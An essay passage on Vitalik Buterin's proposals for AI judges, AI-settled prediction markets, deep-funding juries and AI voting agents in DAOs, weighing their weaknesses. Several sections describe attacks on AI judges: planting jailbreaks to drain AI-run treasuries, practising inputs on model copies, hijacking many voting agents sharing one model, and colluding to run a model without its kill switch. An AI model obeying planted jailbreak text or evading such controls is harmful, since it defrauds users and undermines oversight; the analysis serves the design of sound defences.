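As further defences, Buterin suggested strictly limiting who may query the model and how often, and requiring proof of where each query came from. He also suggested hiding the training data, which might otherwise help an attacker. But if nobody can see the data, whoever selects it can more easily corrupt the model. He therefore proposed that a DAO decide who may contribute data and who may submit queries, while MPC keeps the data and the model encrypted throughout.

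He acknowledged that this could fail. The cryptography might add too much overhead to compete with ordinary closed services. There might be no good way to let many people contribute data while keeping out people who want to corrupt it. The parties running the MPC might collude to break its guarantees, as had happened repeatedly with bridges that move assets between blockchains.

The Orb already uses some of these defences. Its classifier decides whether a living person is in front of the camera, and the registration system treats the answer as binding, so the classifier is an AI judge. The Orb's trusted hardware accepts only images signed by its own camera, so an attacker needs access to an Orb for every attempt. Buterin warned that even this might fail, since people can alter what the camera sees. He hoped that hiding the model, limiting queries and authenticating inputs would together make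 attacks hard enough. Strengthening the other defences might let World rely less on trusted hardware.

World still faces the dilemma of whether to make its classifier open source. Its chief product officer has claimed that everything in the Orb is open source, but that would let attackers study the classifier on their own computers. If World keeps the classifier closed, outsiders have to trust its results.

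The Orb's defence would also be hard to copy for the freelancer's contract, because a camera's signature shows that an image came from that camera, while a signature on a translation shows only who sent it. Limiting each freelancer to three submissions wouldn't help much if one person could open a hundred accounts. The judge would have to require proof of personhood, or at least a deposit for each attempt.

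### Publishing the model later

Buterin thought it was a bad idea to expand the use of AI judges at this stage, but he didn't condemn them outright, because society already depends on them. Social media companies use algorithms to decide which posts and political opinions to promote or suppress, and outsiders can't hold those algorithms to account. He doubted that blockchain experiments would make the situation much worse.

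He was more confident about a modest way to improve it. Whenever a site ranked posts, it could publish a proof of the hash of the model it had used, then release the model after a delay, perhaps a year. Users could confirm that the model matched the hash and test it for bias. By then the site would be using a newer model, so the old one would be less useful to anyone trying to game the rankings.

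Delayed publication suits rankings better than payments. If researchers discover a year later that a site had been unfairly ranking one party's posts lower, they can still press it to change. But a freelancer whom the judge wrongly refused $1,000 needs a way to get the money. The delay also protects less if the new model resembles the old one, since the same tricks may work on both.

If the encrypted judge worked, the same methods could produce an AI for general use, which is what Buterin meant by AI as the objective. Many parties would train and run it together through MPC, so none of them could see inside it or run it alone. He thought this could make an AI more trustworthy to people who fear that its operator will cheat them. It would also have a kill switch, since the AI would stop if enough parties stopped computing. The parties could also limit harmful queries. Both protections depend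 on the parties not colluding, because enough of them could pool their shares to rebuild the model and run it without the switch.

### Prediction markets

Buterin warned in 2024 that if a prediction market relied on an AI judge and somebody found a way to attack the judge, a huge amount of money could disappear in an instant. People in these markets bet on future events, and somebody then has to declare what happened. Delphi, which the company Gensyn launched in April 2026, gives that job to an AI. A market's creator earns 1.5 percent of the trading volume once the market settles, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026).

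Delphi offers both sides of Buterin's dilemma as options. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* explains that the creator writes the prompt and chooses either a closed commercial model or an open one. The open model runs in a controlled environment and produces a receipt, so anyone can repeat the run and get the same answer. Users can't do this with the closed models, as FalconX's *Innovations in Prediction Markets* notes, but those models can search the web for evidence. With an open model, the creator collects evidence from the specified sources and adds it to the prompt.

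The receipt proves what the model answered when given that evidence, but it doesn't prove that the creator submitted all the relevant evidence. The creator holds a position in the market, and could in principle test different selections of evidence on a copy of the model before submitting one. Gensyn lets creators hand settlement to an outside provider, which would help only if the provider is independent.

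*Building Delphi* does not describe any appeal that could reverse a verdict. Gensyn acknowledges that the judge can be wrong and found in testing that a vague prompt was the easiest way to get a wrong settlement. The company argues that users can at least trace a mistake to a particular prompt and model.

Human judges also have serious problems. Polymarket, a much larger prediction market, sends disputes to people who hold the token of a system called UMA, and weights their votes by their holdings. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (2026) counted more than 1,150 disputed markets in part of 2026, and reported that the ten largest wallets hold over half the voting power in most disputes. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found over 300 disputes in a year in which a voter had a financial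 stake in the market they were judging. In one case, a holder with more than a quarter of the tokens forced a "yes" on whether Ukraine had signed a minerals deal, with no evidence that a deal existed.

An AI judge has no bets of its own. a16z crypto, an investor in Gensyn, argues that a model with weights fixed in advance is much harder to manipulate than voters, who can be bribed. It is also faster and cheaper than assembling a panel, and often more consistent than people. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) asked five models to settle 259 disputed Polymarket markets, three times each. The best model matched the token vote in 89.58 percent of cases. Another, Qwen Max, matched it almost as often and gave the same answer all three times in 96 percent of cases.

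These results show that AI can largely reproduce the voters' decisions, but not that those decisions were right. The researchers also relied on instructions to stop the models from looking up information published after the vote. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested three models on 1,189 questions with known outcomes, using a search tool that filtered evidence by date. When the models voted independently, their combined answer was right 83.43 percent of the time, about one percentage point better than the best model alone. When they debated first, accuracy fell to about 76 percent, because confident wrong answers led other models to abandon correct ones.

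Neither study tested the models against someone trying to fool them. Consistency makes a judge fairer to honest users, but it also makes it more useful for an attacker to practise on a copy. The argument from a16z crypto has a similar gap, because an attacker doesn't need to change a model's weights if they can find an input that produces the answer they want.

UMA itself has been more cautious. The AI agent that UMA (2025) described works alongside the people who propose outcomes on Polymarket, but doesn't decide anything. Stocktwits' *UMA's Truth Bot Joins Polymarket, Accuracy Hits 95%* reported that only about 0.4 percent of proposals on UMA face genuine disputes. An error rate of 5 percent would be high for a system that settles most questions without a dispute, although undisputed proposals can also be wrong.

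### Appeals against an AI judge

Gensyn has proposed combining an AI's verdict with an appeal to token holders, who could overturn it only by a large majority. Let ε be the chance that the AI is wrong and α the share of votes needed to overturn it. If the AI is right, an attacker needs α of the votes to change the verdict. If it is wrong, the attacker needs only about 1 − α to block a correction. Gensyn measures the system's vulnerability by multiplying the chance of each case by the share of votes the attacker can do without, and taking the larger result:

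max{(1 − ε)(1 − α), εα}

The vulnerability is smallest when the threshold α equals 1 − ε, where ε is the AI's error rate. For an AI that is wrong 5 percent of the time, the threshold would be 95 percent and the vulnerability 0.0475. If people with bets can influence the initial verdict, as they can on UMA, the lowest achievable vulnerability is 0.5.

The high threshold protects correct verdicts well, but it makes wrong ones very hard to fix. Anyone with slightly more than 5 percent of the votes could block a correction, and some UMA holders have far more than that. The calculation also assumes that bets don't affect how often the AI is wrong. Buterin worries that they do, because a person with money at stake will look for an input that fools it. Gensyn concedes that AI errors tend to follow patterns that attackers can learn, and leaves the manipulation of data sources for later work. In April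 2026 a Polymarket trader won over $21,000 on a Paris temperature bet that depended on a single airport sensor. The sensor's readings contradicted every other weather source in the city, so an AI that read only that sensor would also have got the answer wrong. Authorities are investigating whether somebody tampered with the sensor.

Traditional arbitration keeps a person in charge of the decision. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) introduced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be settled from documents alone. Both parties must agree to use it, and they check its summary of their submissions before it drafts a decision. The AAA says a human arbitrator then reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and issues the award. A scholar quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* questioned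 whether US courts would enforce an award that no person had signed off on. The AAA claims savings starting at 20 to 25 percent in time and 35 to 45 percent in cost, but Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) notes that the system had produced no awards by March 2026.

A human signature is not enough if the person doesn't check the work. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) recounts how the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award on April 22, 2026 because an AI tool had invented the legal citations behind the arbitrator's reasoning. The court allowed arbitrators to use AI for assistance, but not to let it drive their decisions. According to the law firm Gluckstein, binding arbitration generally rules out an appeal, and Quebec law lets courts annul awards only on a few narrow grounds. Those grounds were still enough to undo the mistake. Under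 the draft Ethereum standard, the freelancer's contract would settle the payment once the evaluator gave its verdict, and the client would have no built-in way to challenge that verdict.

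## AI in the governance of online organisations

A DAO may face thousands of legal, technical and financial decisions. Few members have time to study them, and since one vote seldom changes a result, they have little reason to try. In *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel* (February 28, 2025), Buterin wrote that either few people vote, which makes the organisation easy to attack, or most people copy someone influential, who ends up in charge without anyone having decided it. He wanted AI to do most of the work, guided by a small amount of careful human judgement, perhaps only a few hundred bits.

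### One AI in charge

The simplest approach would be to write the members' wishes into a text file and give it to an AI agent, along with the keys to the treasury. Buterin expected many groups to do this, and thought it might soon be good enough for many purposes. He objected to running an institution that is meant to last this way, because people with opposing interests need to see that such an institution favours nobody. He had earlier named four properties that help people see this, and in his view a language model has none of them.

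| A neutral institution | A language model |
|---|---|
| Its rules don't favour particular people or outcomes | Training gives it preferences about both |
| Anyone can read its code and check how it runs | Even if the developer publishes the weights, nobody fully knows what is in them |
| It is simple | It contains tens of billions of bits |
| It seldom changes | AI improves so fast that the organisation would have to replace it every three months |

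A DAO could meet the last condition by freezing its model, but attackers would then have years to practise on it. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* reported his warning in September 2025 that if an AI hands out funding, people will plant jailbreaks and demands for all the money in as many places as they can. One reply proposed using smart contracts to restrict what the AI may do. A spending cap, for example, would limit the damage, but the AI could still favour the most manipulative applicant within the cap. Sreeram Kannan, who founded the crypto project EigenLayer, expected developers to solve jailbreaks fairly quickly, but the four objections in the table would still remain.

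Buterin has since made a similar argument about AI companies, writing that safety should not depend on one laboratory with a decisive lead, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*.

### Simple rules and competing players

Buterin's alternative is to have AIs compete as players, the role he had rated safest in 2024, in a game with simple, fixed rules. Markets already work this way, since property law is fairly stable and most of the intelligence comes from the businesses that compete under it. Anyone could take part, whether with a single AI model, a group of models or a person working with a model, and the designer of the rules wouldn't need to know which. Humans would set the goal and check the results. This works when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as with a sudoku.

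One such game is futarchy, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed long before today's AI. Members vote on a measurable goal, and traders, who can be AIs, bet on which decision will achieve it. Suppose a DAO wants more monthly users and is considering a new app. One market forecasts the number of users if the DAO builds the app, and another forecasts the number if it doesn't. If the forecasts are 12,000 and 10,000, the DAO builds it. Traders who were right about the chosen option make money.

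Futarchy needs a number that somebody can measure later. Kannan pointed out that this is a problem for funding public goods, because no future event will reveal which project most deserved the money. Buterin's other game, which he calls distilled human judgement, avoids the problem by having players predict a jury's opinion.

### Distilled human judgement

Suppose a DAO wants to divide money among a million contributions. Anyone may submit a full list that gives every contribution a share of the credit, and AI makes such lists cheap to produce. A human jury considers perhaps 100 questions carefully. Jurors would find it hard to say what percentage of the total someone deserves, so each question asks which of two contributions, A or B, deserves more credit, and how many times more. The system then compares every list with the jury's answers. For each question, the penalty is:

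(ln(list's ratio) − ln(jury's ratio))²

If the jury says B deserves 2 times A's credit and a list gives B 4 times A's credit, the penalty is (ln 4 − ln 2)² ≈ 0.48. A list that gives B 2.5 times A's credit gets a penalty of only about 0.05. Because the rule uses logarithms, a ratio half the jury's gets the same penalty as one double the jury's, so a list that gives A and B equal credit also gets 0.48. A list's score is the sum of its penalties, and lower is better.

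The final answer can be a blend of lists. The system calculates the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that make the blend match the jury's judgments most closely. In a toy example about who deserved credit for defeating Sauron in *The Lord of the Rings*, the best blend was 0.199 of the list from Anthropic's Claude and 0.801 of the list from the Chinese model DeepSeek. It matched the jury's judgments better than either list alone. The same weights would divide the reward between the people who submitted the lists. Submitting the same list ten times earns nothing extra, because the copies don't improve the blend.

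Some contributors will try to fool the AIs, for instance by producing a lot of impressive-looking but useless code. Buterin suggested letting anyone flag a suspicious item, which the jury would have to examine. The person who flagged it would earn a reward if the jury agreed and pay a penalty if it didn't. AI developers would have a reason to catch such tricks themselves, because missing them would lower their lists' scores.

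### Deep funding

The main test of this idea is deep funding, which tries to pay the developers of the open-source software behind Ethereum. The pilot covered about 30 main components and about 5,000 smaller projects that those components use. Buterin put up a $200,000 prize pool, according to kronosapiens (2025), a volunteer who helped design the jury's task. Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source work, reported a larger planned total of $250,000, with $170,000 for software projects, $40,000 for the models whose results were closest to the jury's and $40,000 for interesting open-source entries.

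Between December 2024 and March 2025, 51 jurors made 611 comparisons. When two jurors compared the same pair of main components, they chose the same winner 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. For the more varied software underneath, they agreed 89 percent of the time. These figures come from only 60 and 28 pairs, respectively. kronosapiens also found little sign that jurors who took longer judged better, and concluded that the method was ready for wider use. The jurors' agreement on the main components, on which the first split of the money depends, supports that conclusion less well than their agreement on the underlying software.

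In late 2025 the organisers ran a contest with 700 expert comparisons of 45 code repositories. The contest drew 30 entries, and the organisers used the winning model to divide funds among the repositories, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. A prediction market ran on the same data. Of ten model builders who received money to trade with, five made a profit and three made a small loss, which suggests that some models could predict the jury's judgements.

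Models did well at a related task in early 2025, when 11 of them forecast how a Gitcoin grants round would divide $1.5 million. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* reports that the best model had an error of 0.016, compared with roughly 0.04 for guessing. But they were predicting the result of an ordinary grants round, not a jury's considered opinion, and past donations were a useful guide. One reader of the retrospective said they had seen no demand for simulated rounds and asked whether anyone would pay for them.

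The contest had encouraged builders to enter several models, since they could collect a prize for whichever did best. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta therefore proposed in *Deep Funding* to replace it with a prediction market, in which builders stake money on the answers they feel sure of. Gitcoin's next version used market prices to allocate $350,000 among 98 repositories and the software they depend on. If the market gave a repository 10 percent of the credit, the repository would be due $35,000. If another market put its originality at 80 percent, the repository would keep $28,000 and pass $7,000 to its dependencies.

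At the time of the organisers' update, the round had attracted about 500 judgements from 50 people and only $1,500 in trades. The organisers planned to finalise the allocations after Gitcoin's following round. They argue that a project can't profitably bid up its own share, because other traders will bet against it and take its money. But each extra percentage point also brings the project $3,500 in funding, more than twice the value of all the trades placed by then, so it could lose money on its bets and still gain overall.

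Allan Niemerg, who built a new app for the jury, described its difficulties in *Lessons from Building Verdict* (2026). In the trial data, jurors disagreed 40 percent of the time about which project deserved more. They also exaggerated the differences. Their median answer gave one project 5 times as much as the other, but the shares that best fitted all their answers implied a median ratio of only 1.8. Maintainers of the main components had to compare long lists of dependencies, many of them irrelevant.

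One juror said that Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, was 999 times as valuable as the coding tool Remix. Combined with the other answers, this gave Solidity about a quarter of all the funding. Under Buterin's formula, a list that put the ratio at 5 would get a penalty of about 28 for that one question, the same as for being wrong by a factor of two on 58 other questions. Yeung and colleagues chose a formula for the market that penalises large errors in proportion to their size instead of their square.

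Finding jurors was a more basic problem. Buterin publicised the new app when it launched in December 2025, but only some 20 people had completed the whole task after about three months. Most of the data came from personal requests, and almost all the judgements about dependencies came from an organiser meeting or calling maintainers. Niemerg concluded that the main constraint was motivation, not the app. Distilled human judgement greatly reduces how many questions people must answer, but it still requires experts' time, and willing experts were as hard to find as attentive voters.

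In March 2026 Buterin praised deep funding for rewarding merit and using AI without taking control away from people, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win*. He thought its design belonged to a "stable era" because it assumes many people will agree to put large sums through a single mechanism.

### Choosing the jury

Buterin left open how to choose jurors. Experts give better answers on subjects they know, but if they choose their own questions, they may favour people they are connected to. The trial used invited jurors. Anyone with an ENS name, a readable name for an Ethereum account, can be a juror in the $350,000 round. An ENS name doesn't show that each juror is a different person, so a committee of three reads the judgements and decides which ones count.

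The committee therefore has more power than the jury. Two of its members come from the Dev Tools Guild, whose repositories were in the trial and carried over into the round. The third is one of the round's operators, who added deep funding's own repository to the list of recipients. None of this shows that they favoured their own projects. They call the committee a stopgap and have asked for better designs. But the outcome depends on three particular people, which conflicts with the first property in Buterin's list. The organisers also made one AI effectively part of the rules for new applicants by letting the trial's winning model shortlist 80 of 201 new repositories, before removing some by hand.

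Niemerg recommends that each project supply at least one evaluator before it can receive money. These evaluators would know the software well, but they would also have a stake in the result.

### Pleasing the jury

To win, an AI has to predict what the jury will say, which may differ from the truth. Yeung and colleagues call the share a project really deserves *w* and the jurors' average bias *b*. Because the market pays out on the jurors' answer, traders who know the bias will push the price to *w* + *b*. If they don't know it, their best estimate is *w*. Yeung and colleagues therefore suggest hiding the jurors' identities until trading ends.

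Hiding names doesn't help much if contestants can study earlier verdicts, and the organisers have published more than 600 of them. One contestant in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* said their entry used only the contest's own data and scoring formula, rather than adding outside data to guess what jurors were thinking. A contestant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* tuned a model on 162 known jury answers and cut its error by about 12 percent, from 1.037 to 0.910, though the contestant measured this on the same 162 answers.

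The second contestant also found that including a project's stars and forks, two measures of popularity on the code-hosting site GitHub, made the predictions worse. Knowing whether the same developers had worked on both a project and its dependency helped more. This is the kind of lesson Buterin hopes AIs will learn from a jury, since it suggests that the jurors cared about more than popularity. But learning the jurors' prejudices would also improve a model's score, so a better score doesn't show which of the two the model has learned.

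The AIs can also influence the jury. Beside each pair of projects, Niemerg's app shows which one an AI would choose and by how much. He based these suggestions on weights by David Gasquez, who had won the 2025 forecasting contest, and told the AI to disagree with them less than 10 percent of the time. For dependencies, AI-generated weights both set the market's opening prices and filled in the form that maintainers were supposed to correct. Niemerg wrote approvingly that the model and the jury's tool "ended up reinforcing each other." Maintainers changed some entries, perhaps four to seven on a list. Where they leave the AI's numbers unchanged, the market is partly judged against the same AI-generated weights that set its opening prices.

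### Shared errors

Buterin expects competition to help because different AIs have different biases. A blend of their lists can cancel out errors in opposite directions, but not errors that all the lists share. Suppose B deserves 2 times A's credit, but one list gives it 3 times and another gives it 4. Any blend of the two will give B between 3 and 4 times A's credit, which is still too high.

AIs may well share errors. When Niemerg tried to simulate the ten most active jurors with a language model, the simulated jurors tended to pick whichever project came first and to default to round multipliers such as 5. In the 2025 forecasting contest, the winning models mostly used the same machine-learning technique. Their important inputs included what projects had received in earlier rounds, so models like these could all undervalue the same new projects.

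An open contest does give people a reason to look for errors that the AIs share. In the example above, someone who submitted a list with a ratio of 1 would pull the blend towards the right answer and earn part of the reward. But this works only if the jury happens to examine that pair or somebody flags it. If the jurors have the same bias as the AIs, the person with the better list loses points.

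### AI agents that vote

On February 21, 2026, Buterin proposed giving each voter a personal AI agent. It would learn its owner's views from their writing, conversations and stated preferences, and vote on their behalf. When it was unsure what they would want, it would explain the issue and ask them. He contrasted this with delegation, in which voters press a button once to choose a delegate and then have little further influence.

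Buterin also proposed tools for the discussion before a vote. AI could summarise what people agree on, so that they could learn from one another before voting. He also described "suggestion markets", in which AIs would bet on proposals and arguments and earn money if the organisation accepted them, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Buterin Says DAOs Struggle With Human Attention Scarcity*. For a confidential matter such as a salary dispute, a member's agent could read the documents inside a sealed computing environment, where nobody else could see inside the agent, and release only its judgement without showing the member the documents.

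Earlier that month Buterin had described Ethereum as a possible base for private, checkable AI. People would run models on their own devices where they could. When they needed a more powerful model, they could pay for it anonymously and check evidence of what the server had run. Agents could use the blockchain to pay each other and post deposits. Privacy matters for voting because an agent that can predict its owner's votes holds a detailed record of their opinions, which an employer or a government might want.

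The proposal mostly fits his earlier caution. A voting agent is a player, so its mistake affects only one vote, whereas an AI judge's mistake would decide the result. But this protection depends on the agents being different from one another. Suppose 1,000 people vote through agents and 600 of the agents run on the same model. An attacker can test the wording of a proposal on a copy of that model until the copy votes for it, then win all 600 votes at once. The information each agent has about its owner provides some variety, but text that hijacks the model may work regardless of that information. Having agents check with their owners when uncertain doesn't help either, because a deceived agent may not be uncertain. Where each person gets one vote, the organisation must also make sure that one person isn't running hundreds of agents.

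In the May 2026 interview *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande discussed the risks of relying too much on automated systems and the growing importance of thinking for oneself. A voter whose AI agent handles 990 of 1,000 decisions has more time to think about the other ten, but gets less practice in judging the 990 and may not notice the agent's mistakes.

BeTrueCore, a project that is developing its own voting system, argues that people should cast their votes themselves. In *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a post on the research forum ethresear.ch, it accepts Buterin's account of low turnout and concentrated power but would allow AI only to read, not to vote. Cryptography would keep each vote secret and hide all results until 20:00, so nobody could follow the crowd. The design is still theoretical. Voters already have too little attention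 to spare, yet each participant would have to make exactly seven decisions a day, which could take up to two hours. The system would also weight votes by the quality of people's past ethical judgements, which someone or something would have to grade.

Limiting AI to reading has better support than the rest of the design. The jurors who used Niemerg's app praised its AI summaries more consistently than any other feature, and said the summaries made them more confident about comparing projects they barely knew. Summaries leave the decision to the voter, although they can still be slanted.
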